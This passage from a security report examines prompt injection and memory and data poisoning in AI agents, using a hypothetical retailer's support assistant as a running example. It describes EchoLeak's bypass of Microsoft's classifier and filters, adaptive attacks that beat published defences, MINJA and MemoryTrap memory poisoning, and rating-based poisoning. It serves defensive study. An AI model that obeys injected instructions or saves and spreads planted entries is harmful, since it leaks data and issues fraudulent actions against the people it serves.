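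David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with extensive permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C recommends assuming that a language model will sometimes be confused and limiting the consequences. If a company cannot accept the remaining risk, it may need to do the job without a language model.

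He worries most that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection. Websites adopted databases long before most had adequate protection, and better defaults made the attack rare only after a decade of break-ins.

### Separating them outside the model

Some researchers think the system can keep instructions and data apart even if the model cannot. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, does this with two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other, which has no tools, reads emails and documents and extracts the values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks whether the rules allow a particular tool to receive it.

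Suppose an employee asks such a system to send a colleague the address mentioned in a supplier's latest email. The program is complete before any model reads that email, and the model that reads it cannot change the program. An instruction hidden in the email therefore cannot add a step, such as forwarding the whole mailbox.

This reply is largely compatible with the NCSC's argument. David C himself cites the work as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through system design. Both sides accept that someone can confuse the model, and they disagree mostly about how much of the problem remains once other software controls its actions.

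At least two problems remain. The supplier's email can still contain a false address, which the program will send. The design is also less suited to tasks whose steps can't be planned in advance. If the employee asks the system to do whatever the supplier's email requests, the email has to influence the plan, so the separation protects little.

CaMeL is also awkward to apply to the support assistant because it treats the user's request as trusted and the documents as untrusted. The shop chain's requests come from customers, any of whom could be an attacker, so the company would have to write the plans itself.

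### How a wrong answer becomes an action

A language model with no tools can only produce text. That text can do harm only if a person acts on it, for example if a customer follows instructions to mix dangerous chemicals.

Tools remove that step. When the support assistant handles a refund, ordinary software takes the order number and amount from the model's output and sends the request to the payment system, using the company's password. The payment system receives a valid request from a trusted program and cannot check whether the model produced it because of the company's policy or because of a sentence in a stranger's email.

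An attacker who controls the model's output therefore gets roughly the same permissions as the model's tools. David C recommends assessing the possible damage by imagining that the attacker can use those tools directly. For the support assistant, this means asking what would happen if every customer could call the refund tool.

He also passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes material from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the company would let that stranger do.

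Permission to read data can be as dangerous as permission to act. An assistant that can search a company's files and send data outside the company can leak those files, even if neither permission seems alarming alone.

### EchoLeak

The best-known example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The company Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to leak confidential information, even if the employee never clicked on anything.

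*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the leak to a combination of four conditions. Copilot read email from outsiders, had access to the organisation's content, followed instructions in text it retrieved, and could send a request outside the organisation. Removing any one of these conditions would probably have stopped this attack.

Microsoft had tried to prevent such leaks with a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers and a restriction on which websites the display could contact. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the researchers found a gap in each and got past all three.

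Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to do anything. The public record of the flaw appeared on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so EchoLeak is known only as a demonstration against a real product.

Public records differ on how severe the EchoLeak flaw was. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database, classifies it as command injection and lists Microsoft's severity score of 9.3, which is critical. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, which is high.

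A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data leaked from OpenAI's servers, where the agent ran, so a company that monitored only its own computers might have seen nothing unusual. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after the researchers reported it, and there is no public evidence of an attack on users.

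### Agent flaws and criminal interest in 2026

Researchers continued to find such problems as agents gained more permissions. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four findings published within about ten days in July. In one, Manifold Security found that any other extension in a user's browser could get Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, to read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The assistant did not check whether a click that started one of its built-in tasks had come from the user.

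Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking. The flaw is partly an ordinary software mistake, since a programmer could add the missing check without changing the model, but the assistant's permissions made it serious.

Coding agents have a similar weakness because they usually work with a programmer's permissions. In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) reports that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could manipulate such agents into accessing sensitive data.

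In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals, too, were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way. This is stronger evidence of a threat than another laboratory demonstration, because criminals have little reason to build tools they don't expect to use. It does not show how often the tools work or how much anyone has lost.

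Losses may also be hard to count, because a successful injection can look like a legitimate request from the company's own software. The shop chain might record a fraudulent refund as an ordinary mistake by the assistant.

### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have proposed many defences against prompt injection, often with impressive test results. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. Many tests use a fixed collection of old attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works.

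Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Some defences targeted prompt injection and others targeted jailbreaks. The team used automated methods that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and improved the next proposal. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

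Most of the defences had originally reported success rates close to zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These were the results for some of the defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which parts of the input to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
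| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model looks for attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model looks for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The standard attacks in the same test environment had success rates as low as 1% against the two prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The defences mainly stopped attacks that were already known.

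On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The participants had only limited information about the systems they were attacking.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately chose pessimistic test conditions. They gave their automated attackers plenty of computing power and let them see the detectors' confidence scores, which many real attackers could not see. One result combines the efforts of 500 people, so it does not show what one person could do in an afternoon. The percentages come from different tests, so they are a poor guide to which defence is best. But the study is strong evidence that a low success rate for old attacks does very little to predict how well new ones will work.

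### Newer models and newer tests

Models have improved since that study. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company's published account of how it tested the model, listed resistance to prompt injection among the largest safety gains over the previous Opus model, whether the model was writing code, operating a computer or using a browser. On 1 September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model as Anthropic's most robust so far on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Three weeks later, Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its own *System Card* (2026).

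A system that resists injected instructions may still comply with harmful requests from its user. In a separate set of tests of coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. An assessor should therefore look for the result that matches the attacker in question.

Smaller models have improved as well. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, where most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its graphical interface. Most of Anthropic's safety tests of Haiku left out the safeguards that protect the model in actual use, so the complete system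 may be safer than the model was in those tests.

These results make it likely that the newest models are harder to manipulate than the ones Nasr and colleagues attacked, but they do not show that the problem is solved. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its models well, although it deserves credit for publishing results by type of use. None of the results applies directly to the support assistant, which runs on a different model.

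An independent test in August 2026 shows how a good result can mislead. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Auto Mode replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. A firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, an experienced security researcher, then designed an attack for this system and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

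Both results can be accurate. If no attack succeeds in 720 independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.4%. But if those runs are 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, the repeats add little information about other scenarios, and the limit based on 72 independent scenarios is about 4%. That limit also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, and attackers will look for attacks that don't.

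### Why one number misleads

A low success rate per attempt may be little comfort if an attacker can try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker needs 69 attempts for a better-than-even chance.

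| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not fully independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) when it operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If attempts were independent, that chance would be 86% after only ten attempts and practically 100% after 200.

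The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, an attack might always succeed in 20% of scenarios and never in the rest. The success rate would then be 20% after either one attempt or 200. The formula therefore tends to overstate the danger when an attacker repeats the same attack against the same defence. It can also understate the danger when an attacker learns from each failure and makes better attempts later.

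Attacks on the same model had a success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface, the extra safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Because the rate depends on the task, the safeguards and the number of attempts, a supplier who quotes a single figure should be able to state all three.

Limiting attempts helps protect the support assistant. If each malicious email has a 1% chance of success and the company blocks a sender after five suspicious emails, that sender has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can open more email accounts, but this takes effort. They can also practise on the original downloaded model, where no limit applies. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack and the failures may expose them.

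### Protection and lost usefulness

Each defence protects against something different, and most of them make the assistant less useful in some way.

| Defence | Protection | Cost to the shop chain |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Fewer attacks succeed, but new ones may still work | The expense of training and retesting |
| Input filter | Stops many known or careless attacks | Some genuine emails get blocked |
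| Human approval | Stops bad actions that the reviewer recognises | Staff time and slower answers |
| Restricted permissions | Limits the damage whatever the model produces | The assistant cannot handle some requests |
| A design such as CaMeL | Outside text cannot choose the actions | More engineering, and less flexibility |

Training is the defence least visible to customers. A more cautious model could refuse too many reasonable requests, but developers can sometimes make a model safer while also reducing wrongful refusals. Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 3.05% for the previous Haiku. That test measured general caution, not resistance to injection, so it is only indirect evidence.

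When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can flag far more genuine emails than attacks. Suppose the shop chain receives 20,000 emails a month, 20 of which contain an injection, and its filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other emails. It would catch 18 attacks and miss two, but it would also flag about 200 emails from genuine customers, so only one in 12 flagged emails would be an attack. Nasr and colleagues found that the detectors they tested already raised more false alarms than the other defences, and that combining several filters did not stop their attacks. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

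How well human approval works depends on what the reviewer can see. An employee can usually tell whether a customer deserves a refund from the order and the refund history, but not from a message that says only "Approve refund of $40?" People who approve hundreds of harmless actions will probably stop reading the requests closely. This is one reason companies replace approval requests with automatic checks like Auto Mode, which attackers can then target too.

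Restricted permissions and separation by design do not depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the attack makes no difference. Someone still has to write the restrictions correctly, and EchoLeak involved a gap in this kind of control. But such a gap is an ordinary software flaw that a programmer can find and fix.

### The refund tool

The Willison–Bista rule is a good starting point for the shop chain. Customers may request refunds on their own orders but may not issue them. The assistant should therefore be able to submit a customer's refund request, and other software should decide whether to pay it.

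In a simplified version of CaMeL, the company writes the plan once. A model without tools reads the email and fills in a short form with an order number, an item and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary software then checks that the order belongs to the customer, that the return period has not ended and that the refund does not exceed the price paid. It refunds only the original payment method. An attacker could still use injected text to put false information in the form, but could not skip the checks or redirect the money.

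The sender's address is not enough to identify the customer, because an attacker can forge it. The customer should confirm the request by logging in to their account. This adds a step for honest customers, and some of them will complain.

The company also has to decide which refunds need an employee's approval. Suppose it handles 2,000 refunds a month and each review takes three minutes. Reviewing all of them would take 100 hours, and the reviewers would soon approve most of them out of habit. If only the 10% above $50 need approval, the reviews take ten hours and employees can check each refund properly. A fraudster could still get up to $50 on a real order, so the payment system should also stop automatic refunds when the daily total is unusually high.

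These rules cannot determine whether a customer is telling the truth, so someone who falsely says that a zip broke will sometimes get a refund, as they would from a human employee. The assistant also has to pass unusual cases to staff, such as when a customer's old bank account has closed.

Protecting the refund tool does not stop the assistant from leaking information in its replies. While it answers one customer, it should have access only to that customer's orders and notes. It then could not reveal another customer's address, even if it followed an injected instruction to do so.

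The assessor should test the model and the restrictions separately. To test the model, people who know how the defences work try to manipulate the complete assistant with harmless test orders. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving testers this information, since a real attacker may eventually work it out. The testers should record how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, and report the results for each kind of goal separately.

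To test the restrictions, the assessor assumes that the attack on the model has succeeded. The assessor replaces the model's output with improper refund requests, such as one for another customer's order or one above the limit, and checks that the payment system rejects them all. This test takes little effort and gives the same result each time, so the company can repeat it after every change to the software. Even one improper payment is a definite failure, whatever the model's success rate was.

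The assessor should also check what the assistant saved during the tests, because injected text that ends up in a customer note can return in a later conversation.

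## Checking what the system remembers and learns after release

The support assistant keeps changing after its release, so a test result applies only to the version tested. A month later, the assistant may have thousands of new customer notes, and the company may have retrained its model on rated conversations. An attacker who influenced the notes or the retraining could change the assistant's behaviour without breaking into anything.

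A test report should identify the exact model file, system prompt, notes and documents the assistant was using. The assessor should repeat the main tests on every retrained model before it goes into use, and check the stored notes regularly in between.

### Rereading and relearning

Some lasting changes are in persistent state, which the model rereads. For example, the company's software adds the customer notes to the model's input before each reply, without changing the model's parameters. A false note therefore works like a prompt injection that the software repeats for the attacker.

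Documents, settings and skills (saved procedures that an agent follows when a similar task comes up) can have the same effect. Saved settings can also do damage through ordinary software flaws. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes flaws in the coding agent Claude Code that let malicious project settings run commands and steal API keys when a user opened an untrusted project.

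Other changes are to the model's parameters, as in the shop chain's monthly retraining. Some systems instead use online learning, which updates the model continually as new data arrives. In test-time training, the system adjusts some parameters to suit the input it is handling. If it keeps the adjustment after answering instead of discarding it, an attacker's input could affect later users.

| | Persistent state | Changed parameters |
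|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it | Anyone whose text the assistant might save, and staff | Anyone whose conversations or ratings enter the training data, and staff |
| How long an effect lasts | Until someone deletes the entry, it expires or searches stop finding it | Until the company replaces the model, though later training may weaken or strengthen it |
| Who else it reaches | Anyone whose conversation brings up the entry | Potentially every user of that model |
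| How to undo it | Delete the entry and all its copies | Restore an earlier model, or retrain without the bad data |

Deleting a bad conversation from the training data does not change a model that has already learned from it. Researchers are trying to develop ways to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining, which is called machine unlearning. It is hard to confirm that all of the influence is gone, so a company that has kept an earlier model is usually safer restoring it.

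### What is known about Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard example of users corrupting a system that learns. It began posting racist and sexist messages on Twitter within hours of its release in March 2016.

In its first statement, quoted by Ingram (2016), Microsoft called Tay a machine-learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited a vulnerability. The company admitted to a critical oversight but did not explain the vulnerability.

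The familiar explanation is that users told Tay to repeat offensive phrases, which it learned and used later. PCWorld reported this at the time as something that "many believe". A later account in the AI Incident Database states it as fact.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay repeated phrases on request, which does not require any learning. Some of its offensive posts were answers to ordinary questions, so repetition on request cannot explain all of them. Tay may have saved users' phrases and reused them, its parameters may have changed, or the offensive material may have been in its original training data. Microsoft has not published enough to determine which explanation is correct.

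Tay is usually described as a case of poisoning, which is plausible but unproven. If Tay had only echoed its users, removing the repeat function would be enough to fix it, but if it had learned from them, the model would also need replacing.

### Experiments on memory and document indexes

Researchers have since tested attacks on stored information directly, and the later experiments generally give the attacker less access.

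Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent in *AgentPoison*. They assumed that the attacker could add entries to the agent's memory or document collection and that a trigger would appear in the user's request. Fewer than 0.1% of the entries were malicious, and performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1%. *RevPRAG* (2024) describes similar attacks on document collections, including PoisonedRAG, in which planted text leads a model to give the attacker's chosen answer.

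An attacker may be able to corrupt an agent's memory without direct access to it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user sends requests that lead the agent to save misleading records of its own work. The agent later uses these records as examples. A doctor using a health-records agent could then ask about one patient and receive another patient's data. The attack depends on users sharing one memory, or on the attacker getting into the victim's account.

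In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack under more realistic conditions. It worked more than half the time when the memory started out empty, but almost never when the memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the patient concerned.

In two other studies, the attacker controlled only outside material that the agent reads, such as web pages or emails. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems by adding malicious text to a single tool result, then giving the agent a series of ordinary tasks, each in a new conversation.

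| Study | What the attacker can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (AgentPoison) | Write to the memory or documents, and rely on a trigger in the request | The agent retrieved the malicious entries 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time |
| Dong and colleagues (MINJA) | Send requests to an agent with shared memory | The agent stored the malicious records 98.2% of the time, and the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time |
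| Sunil and colleagues | The same as in MINJA | Success fell from 62% to 7% on one model and from 53% to 0% on another when genuine records were present |
| Dash and colleagues | Control outside material | 50% average success, where success means getting the malicious content into memory |
| Yang and colleagues | Control one tool result | The text affected 8% to 21% of later tasks, or 9% to 46% after automated tuning |

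The percentages measure different things and so cannot be used to rank the attacks, but they show that an attack can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the memory system Graphiti stored untuned malicious text in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In one run they inspected, Graphiti saved the text word for word, but its search returned short facts that left it out. An assessor who looked only at the agent's answers would have missed the malicious entry, which a different question might retrieve.

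### How much genuine memory protects

Genuine records protected the health-records agent because they resembled the doctor's question more closely than the malicious ones did, so the software retrieved them first. Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients and two small models. Their result suggests that a new customer of the shop chain would lack this protection, because there would be no genuine notes for the software to retrieve ahead of the first false one.

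Yang and colleagues found a similar effect when they first filled each memory with about 50 harmless conversations. The malicious text then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. But in Memora, the most affected system, it still changed at least one later task in 45% of runs, because each run included many later tasks.

Adding harmless history also changed how the memory systems ranked. Letta, another memory system, did badly without it. The malicious text affected about 15% of Letta's later tasks, and the rate stayed the same even more than 30 tasks after the attack. When the history was added, the text affected none of them. A published ranking of memory products is therefore a poor substitute for testing the assistant with a realistic set of notes.

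The most important result for repair is that malicious text spread to new memory entries. An agent that acted on a bad entry sometimes wrote a new one about what it had done. With the tuned attacks, later copies appeared in 37% to 63% of the tasks in which the agent retrieved malicious text, depending on the memory system. Deleting only the original entry would have left those copies in place.

### How bad entries get saved

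Dash and colleagues describe four ways an agent can write to its own memory. It may follow an explicit request to remember something, or a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant. It may summarise a conversation that has become too long. Some agents also turn a completed task into a skill.

Researchers found that agents typically saved whatever the model decided to save without checking it first, and kept no reliable record of where each entry came from. Skills are particularly risky because some agents revise them after each use and treat any step that ran without an error as correct. A malicious step can therefore become a permanent part of the skill.

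Filters against prompt injection mostly look for instructions, so they tend to miss false statements that read like normal facts, such as a false claim about a company's return policy.

Some published attacks would be easy to stop. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one earlier attack worked only if the agent saved the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would defeat it.

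Testing also has to continue beyond the conversation where the attack takes place. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks that have no harmful effect until a later session. To catch these, the assessor can send the assistant a test email, start a new conversation and check whether the assistant behaves differently.

### MemoryTrap

Cisco, which sells network and security products, found a way to corrupt the memory of Claude Code and named the attack MemoryTrap. It required the user to work on an untrusted project and approve installing a malicious software package. The package could then rewrite the agent's memory files for all of that user's projects.

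The effect continued across projects, sessions and restarts. In a demonstration, the agent recommended storing a secret key in a source file that the user would share with others, and gave no warning. Switching off the memory feature did not protect the user, because the attack could switch it back on.

The software package was an ordinary means of attack, and malicious code running with a user's permissions can do plenty of harm without touching an AI agent. The agent's memory helped the attacker further because the agent could keep giving bad advice after the user had removed the package.

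The memory files had so much influence because Claude Code put part of them in its system prompt, which Anthropic changed in version 2.1.50. Anthropic also told Cisco that it trusts anything running as the user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is a common position in software security, but many programmers would not know that removing a bad package might leave its instructions behind.

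OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by a member of the Cisco team, says the change limits the specific route the team found. The change does not stop other software from editing the files. Cisco reported a demonstration, not an attack on a real victim.

### Poisoning through users' ratings

The shop chain's monthly retraining gives customers some influence over the parameters. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much harm a user could do with questions and ratings alone. The attacker could ask questions that made a false answer likely and then rate that answer highly, but could not write the model's answers.

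They simulated this with two open models of about 7 billion parameters and mixed the malicious ratings with ordinary ones. In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 training examples were malicious. On multiple-choice questions, the share of answers that accepted a made-up animal as real rose from 5% to as much as 65%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to about 81%.

Adding ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

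The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. At the usual amounts of malicious data, it rarely repeated the false facts. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, it did so in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming was an exception, with the model writing the insecure code in 60% of its answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact. If they are right, overly generous refunds are a greater risk to the shop chain than invented products, because the model already knows how to approve a refund.

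Hillel and colleagues also tried a second training method. They described its effects as comparable to those of the first, but the figures they give are far lower, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They did not test any commercial system, and a company may filter its ratings before using them.

An attacker who can also write the answers is more dangerous. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) planted preference data that favoured positive mentions of a chosen name. In the strongest cases, the model mentioned the name positively in at least 95% of test answers after three rounds of training. Negative mentions were harder to produce. At the shop chain, a dishonest employee who writes replies to customers is closer to having this access than any customer is.

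### Evidence from deployed systems

The best evidence of real attempts to manipulate what assistants remember comes from advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts meant to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. The prompts were in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses, and Microsoft found no criminal groups among them. Many of the links were behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page.

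This shows that businesses are trying to influence assistants' memories, but not how often they succeed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several of the reported behaviours. Microsoft sells security software that searches for such links, so it has some interest in drawing attention to them.

There is even less evidence of attacks through ratings. Nobody has publicly confirmed that malicious ratings changed a commercial language model. The attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on VirusTotal show that people do manipulate deployed systems that learn, but neither attack involved a language model.

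### Older attacks of the same kind

Security specialists have dealt with malicious stored data for decades. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker posts a comment that contains code, the website saves it, and later visitors' browsers run it. One comment can reach many people, as can one false note in an AI system's shared memory. Websites prevent the attack by encoding saved comments so that browsers display the code as text. There is no equally reliable way to keep a language model from treating a saved note as instructions.

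A false note in an assistant's memory also resembles a poisoned cache. Servers that look up the network addresses of websites keep recent answers to save time. If an attacker gets a false answer into such a server, its users may reach the wrong machine until the entry expires or an administrator clears it. The server can then fetch the correct address from an official source. A note about a customer, however, often has no official source to check it against, and the assistant may have used it to write other notes.

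Spam filters that learn from users' reports are the closest parallel to retraining on ratings. Spammers can report genuine mail as spam or mark their own messages as safe. In both cases, the remedies are to limit each person's influence, keep earlier versions of the system and retrain without the bad reports or ratings. Microsoft compares its findings to manipulated search results and to adware, unwanted software that keeps showing advertisements.

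Persistent attacks and systems that learn from hostile users both existed before, but it is new for the model to select what to save and reword it. A false statement can become a summary, a customer preference or a step in a skill, with no wording in common with the original. An administrator can search a website's database for a malicious script, but searching for the text of the attacker's email may miss these reworded copies.

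### A recovery in the support assistant

Suppose that on day 3, a fraudster's email leads the assistant to save a false note on the fraudster's account that a manager has agreed this customer need not return damaged goods. The fraudster then reports several items as damaged, receives refunds, keeps the goods and gives each conversation the highest rating. Eight of these conversations enter the training data for day 30. On day 40, an employee notices that the customer never returned any of the items.

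By then, the note has been in use for 37 days, affecting one account, and the retrained model has been answering every customer for ten days.

The company should first stop the damage from spreading. It suspends new notes and the next retraining, and has employees handle refunds for damaged goods. It then switches back to the model it used before day 30. That model came from the retraining on day 0, so it cannot have learned from a note written on day 3. The company copies the notes and logs before deleting anything, because it will need them to trace the attack.

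| What to find | What to do with it | Record that makes this possible |
|---|---|---|
| The false note | Delete it | A history of each note, with the time and the conversation that produced it |
| The email behind it, and any similar emails | Block the sender and check the other accounts | The original emails |
| Later notes and summaries based on the false one | Delete or correct them | A list of the stored entries in the model's input each time it wrote a new one |
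| Answers and refunds that relied on the note | Correct them and try to recover the money | Logs of retrieved notes and of requests to the refund tool |
| The eight conversations in the training data | Remove them | A list of the conversations used in each retraining |
| The model from day 30 | Take it out of use and keep a copy for comparison | Every earlier model file, with its date, checksum and settings |

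Logs that go back only 30 days would not be enough, because on day 40 they would begin at day 10, a week after the email arrived. A company would have this problem if it relied only on the search tool that Microsoft recommends for finding malicious links, which covers at most 30 days of raw data. Keeping every email for years creates a privacy risk, but the company can keep identifiers, times and checksums for longer than the full text. It could use these to find which notes to delete, though not to recover exactly what the fraudster wrote.

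Restoring the whole notes database from the day 2 backup would remove the false note and any copies, but also more than five weeks of genuine notes. Deleting only the affected entries would lose fewer genuine notes, provided the logs show how the entries are connected. The company must also mark the backups made since day 3, or restoring one later could bring the false note back.

The retrained model may not have changed much. If the training data contained 3,000 conversations, the fraudster's eight were about 0.3% of it, far fewer than the 100 malicious examples that had a clear effect in the study by Hillel and colleagues. That study used other models and another task, so the company should still compare the models from day 0 and day 30 on the same test emails. If the newer model waives returns more often, the company also needs to check refunds to other customers. Checking ten days of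 refunds would take about 33 hours, at 2,000 refunds a month and three minutes per refund.

The company can then retrain from the day 0 model with the cleaned data. It should leave out conversations from days 30 to 40 until it has finished the comparison, because the suspect model generated the answers in them and the next model could learn the same mistake.

Three tests would then show whether the cleanup worked. First, the assessor asks about damaged goods from the fraudster's account and from several others, always in new conversations. The assessor also checks which notes the software retrieves, since a remaining copy might not affect every answer. Finally, the assessor sends a harmless version of the original email to an isolated copy of the assistant to see whether it still saves a false note.

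### Preventing the next false note

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview about MemoryTrap, Cisco researcher Idan Habler recommends treating an agent's memory as strictly as passwords and important settings. He suggests recording where each entry came from, giving entries expiry dates and requiring explicit authorisation.

| Measure | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
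|---|---|---|
| An employee approves new notes | Could stop the false note on day 3 | Takes staff time, and the reviewer may believe the note |
| Source labels | Mark the note as a customer's claim, so software can keep it out of refund decisions | Summaries may lose the label |
| Expiry after 30 days | Removes the note on day 33 | Comes after the retraining, and also removes useful notes |
| Separate notes for each customer | Keeps the note away from other customers | Retraining combines everyone's conversations |
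| Frozen model versions | Allow the company to go back on day 40 | Leave the note in place |

A 14-day expiry period would have removed the note on day 17 and probably kept some of the eight conversations out of the training data. But if the assistant had copied the note on day 16, the copy would have lasted until day 30. A copy should therefore expire on the same day as the original entry.

Automatic trust scores could replace some human approval, but Sunil and colleagues found the threshold hard to set because a strict one rejected every entry and a loose one let subtle attacks through.

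For the shop chain, the best protection is probably to save much less. The assistant could fill in a few fixed fields, such as the customer's preferred language and contact method, and get everything else from the order database. There would be no field for a note about a manager's promise, and only employees could record such promises.

The company could also wait 45 days before using a conversation for training. The fraudster's first conversation after the false note then could not have entered the training data before day 48, eight days after the employee noticed the missing goods. With this delay, the model would adapt more slowly to new products and policies, but the assistant can look up most of those in its documents.

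## Reporting, repairing and retesting a flaw

An assessor who finds a flaw has to report it to the people who can repair it, and later check whether the repair worked. Security specialists have a long-established routine for this in ordinary software, but parts of it work poorly when the flaw is in a model.

Suppose the assessor of the support assistant finds two flaws. The first is an ordinary software flaw in a cache server beside the inference engine, and it lets anyone who can connect to the server run code there. The second is in the model. In 12 of 60 attempts, emails making a certain kind of false claim led the assistant to issue refunds after the return period had ended. The company has not yet added the checks outside the model that would block such refunds.

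### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the product's maintainer. They agree on a period in which the finder stays silent while the maintainer prepares a fix, then publish the flaw and the fix together. The silence keeps the flaw from attackers who have not discovered it, and the deadline discourages the maintainer from delaying the fix. The organiser of Pwn2Own, for example, gives vendors 90 days.

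This routine can also handle some flaws that attackers exploit through a model. CIRCL's copy of the CVE list includes a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. A researcher reported it through GitLab's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find flaws. Customers could then install the fixed version for their release series (17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2). The routine worked because GitLab controls the product and releases it in numbered versions.

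The assessor's two findings would probably go through the process differently:

| Step | Cache flaw | Refund flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The attack works every time | The attack works in 12 of 60 attempts |
| Private report | To the project that maintains the cache | To the shop chain and the model's developer |
| Analysis | A programmer finds the faulty code | The developer may not see the problem in the original model |
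| Repair | A new version of the software | Some mixture of restrictions, filtering and retraining |
| Publication | A CVE number and a list of affected versions | Possibly nothing |
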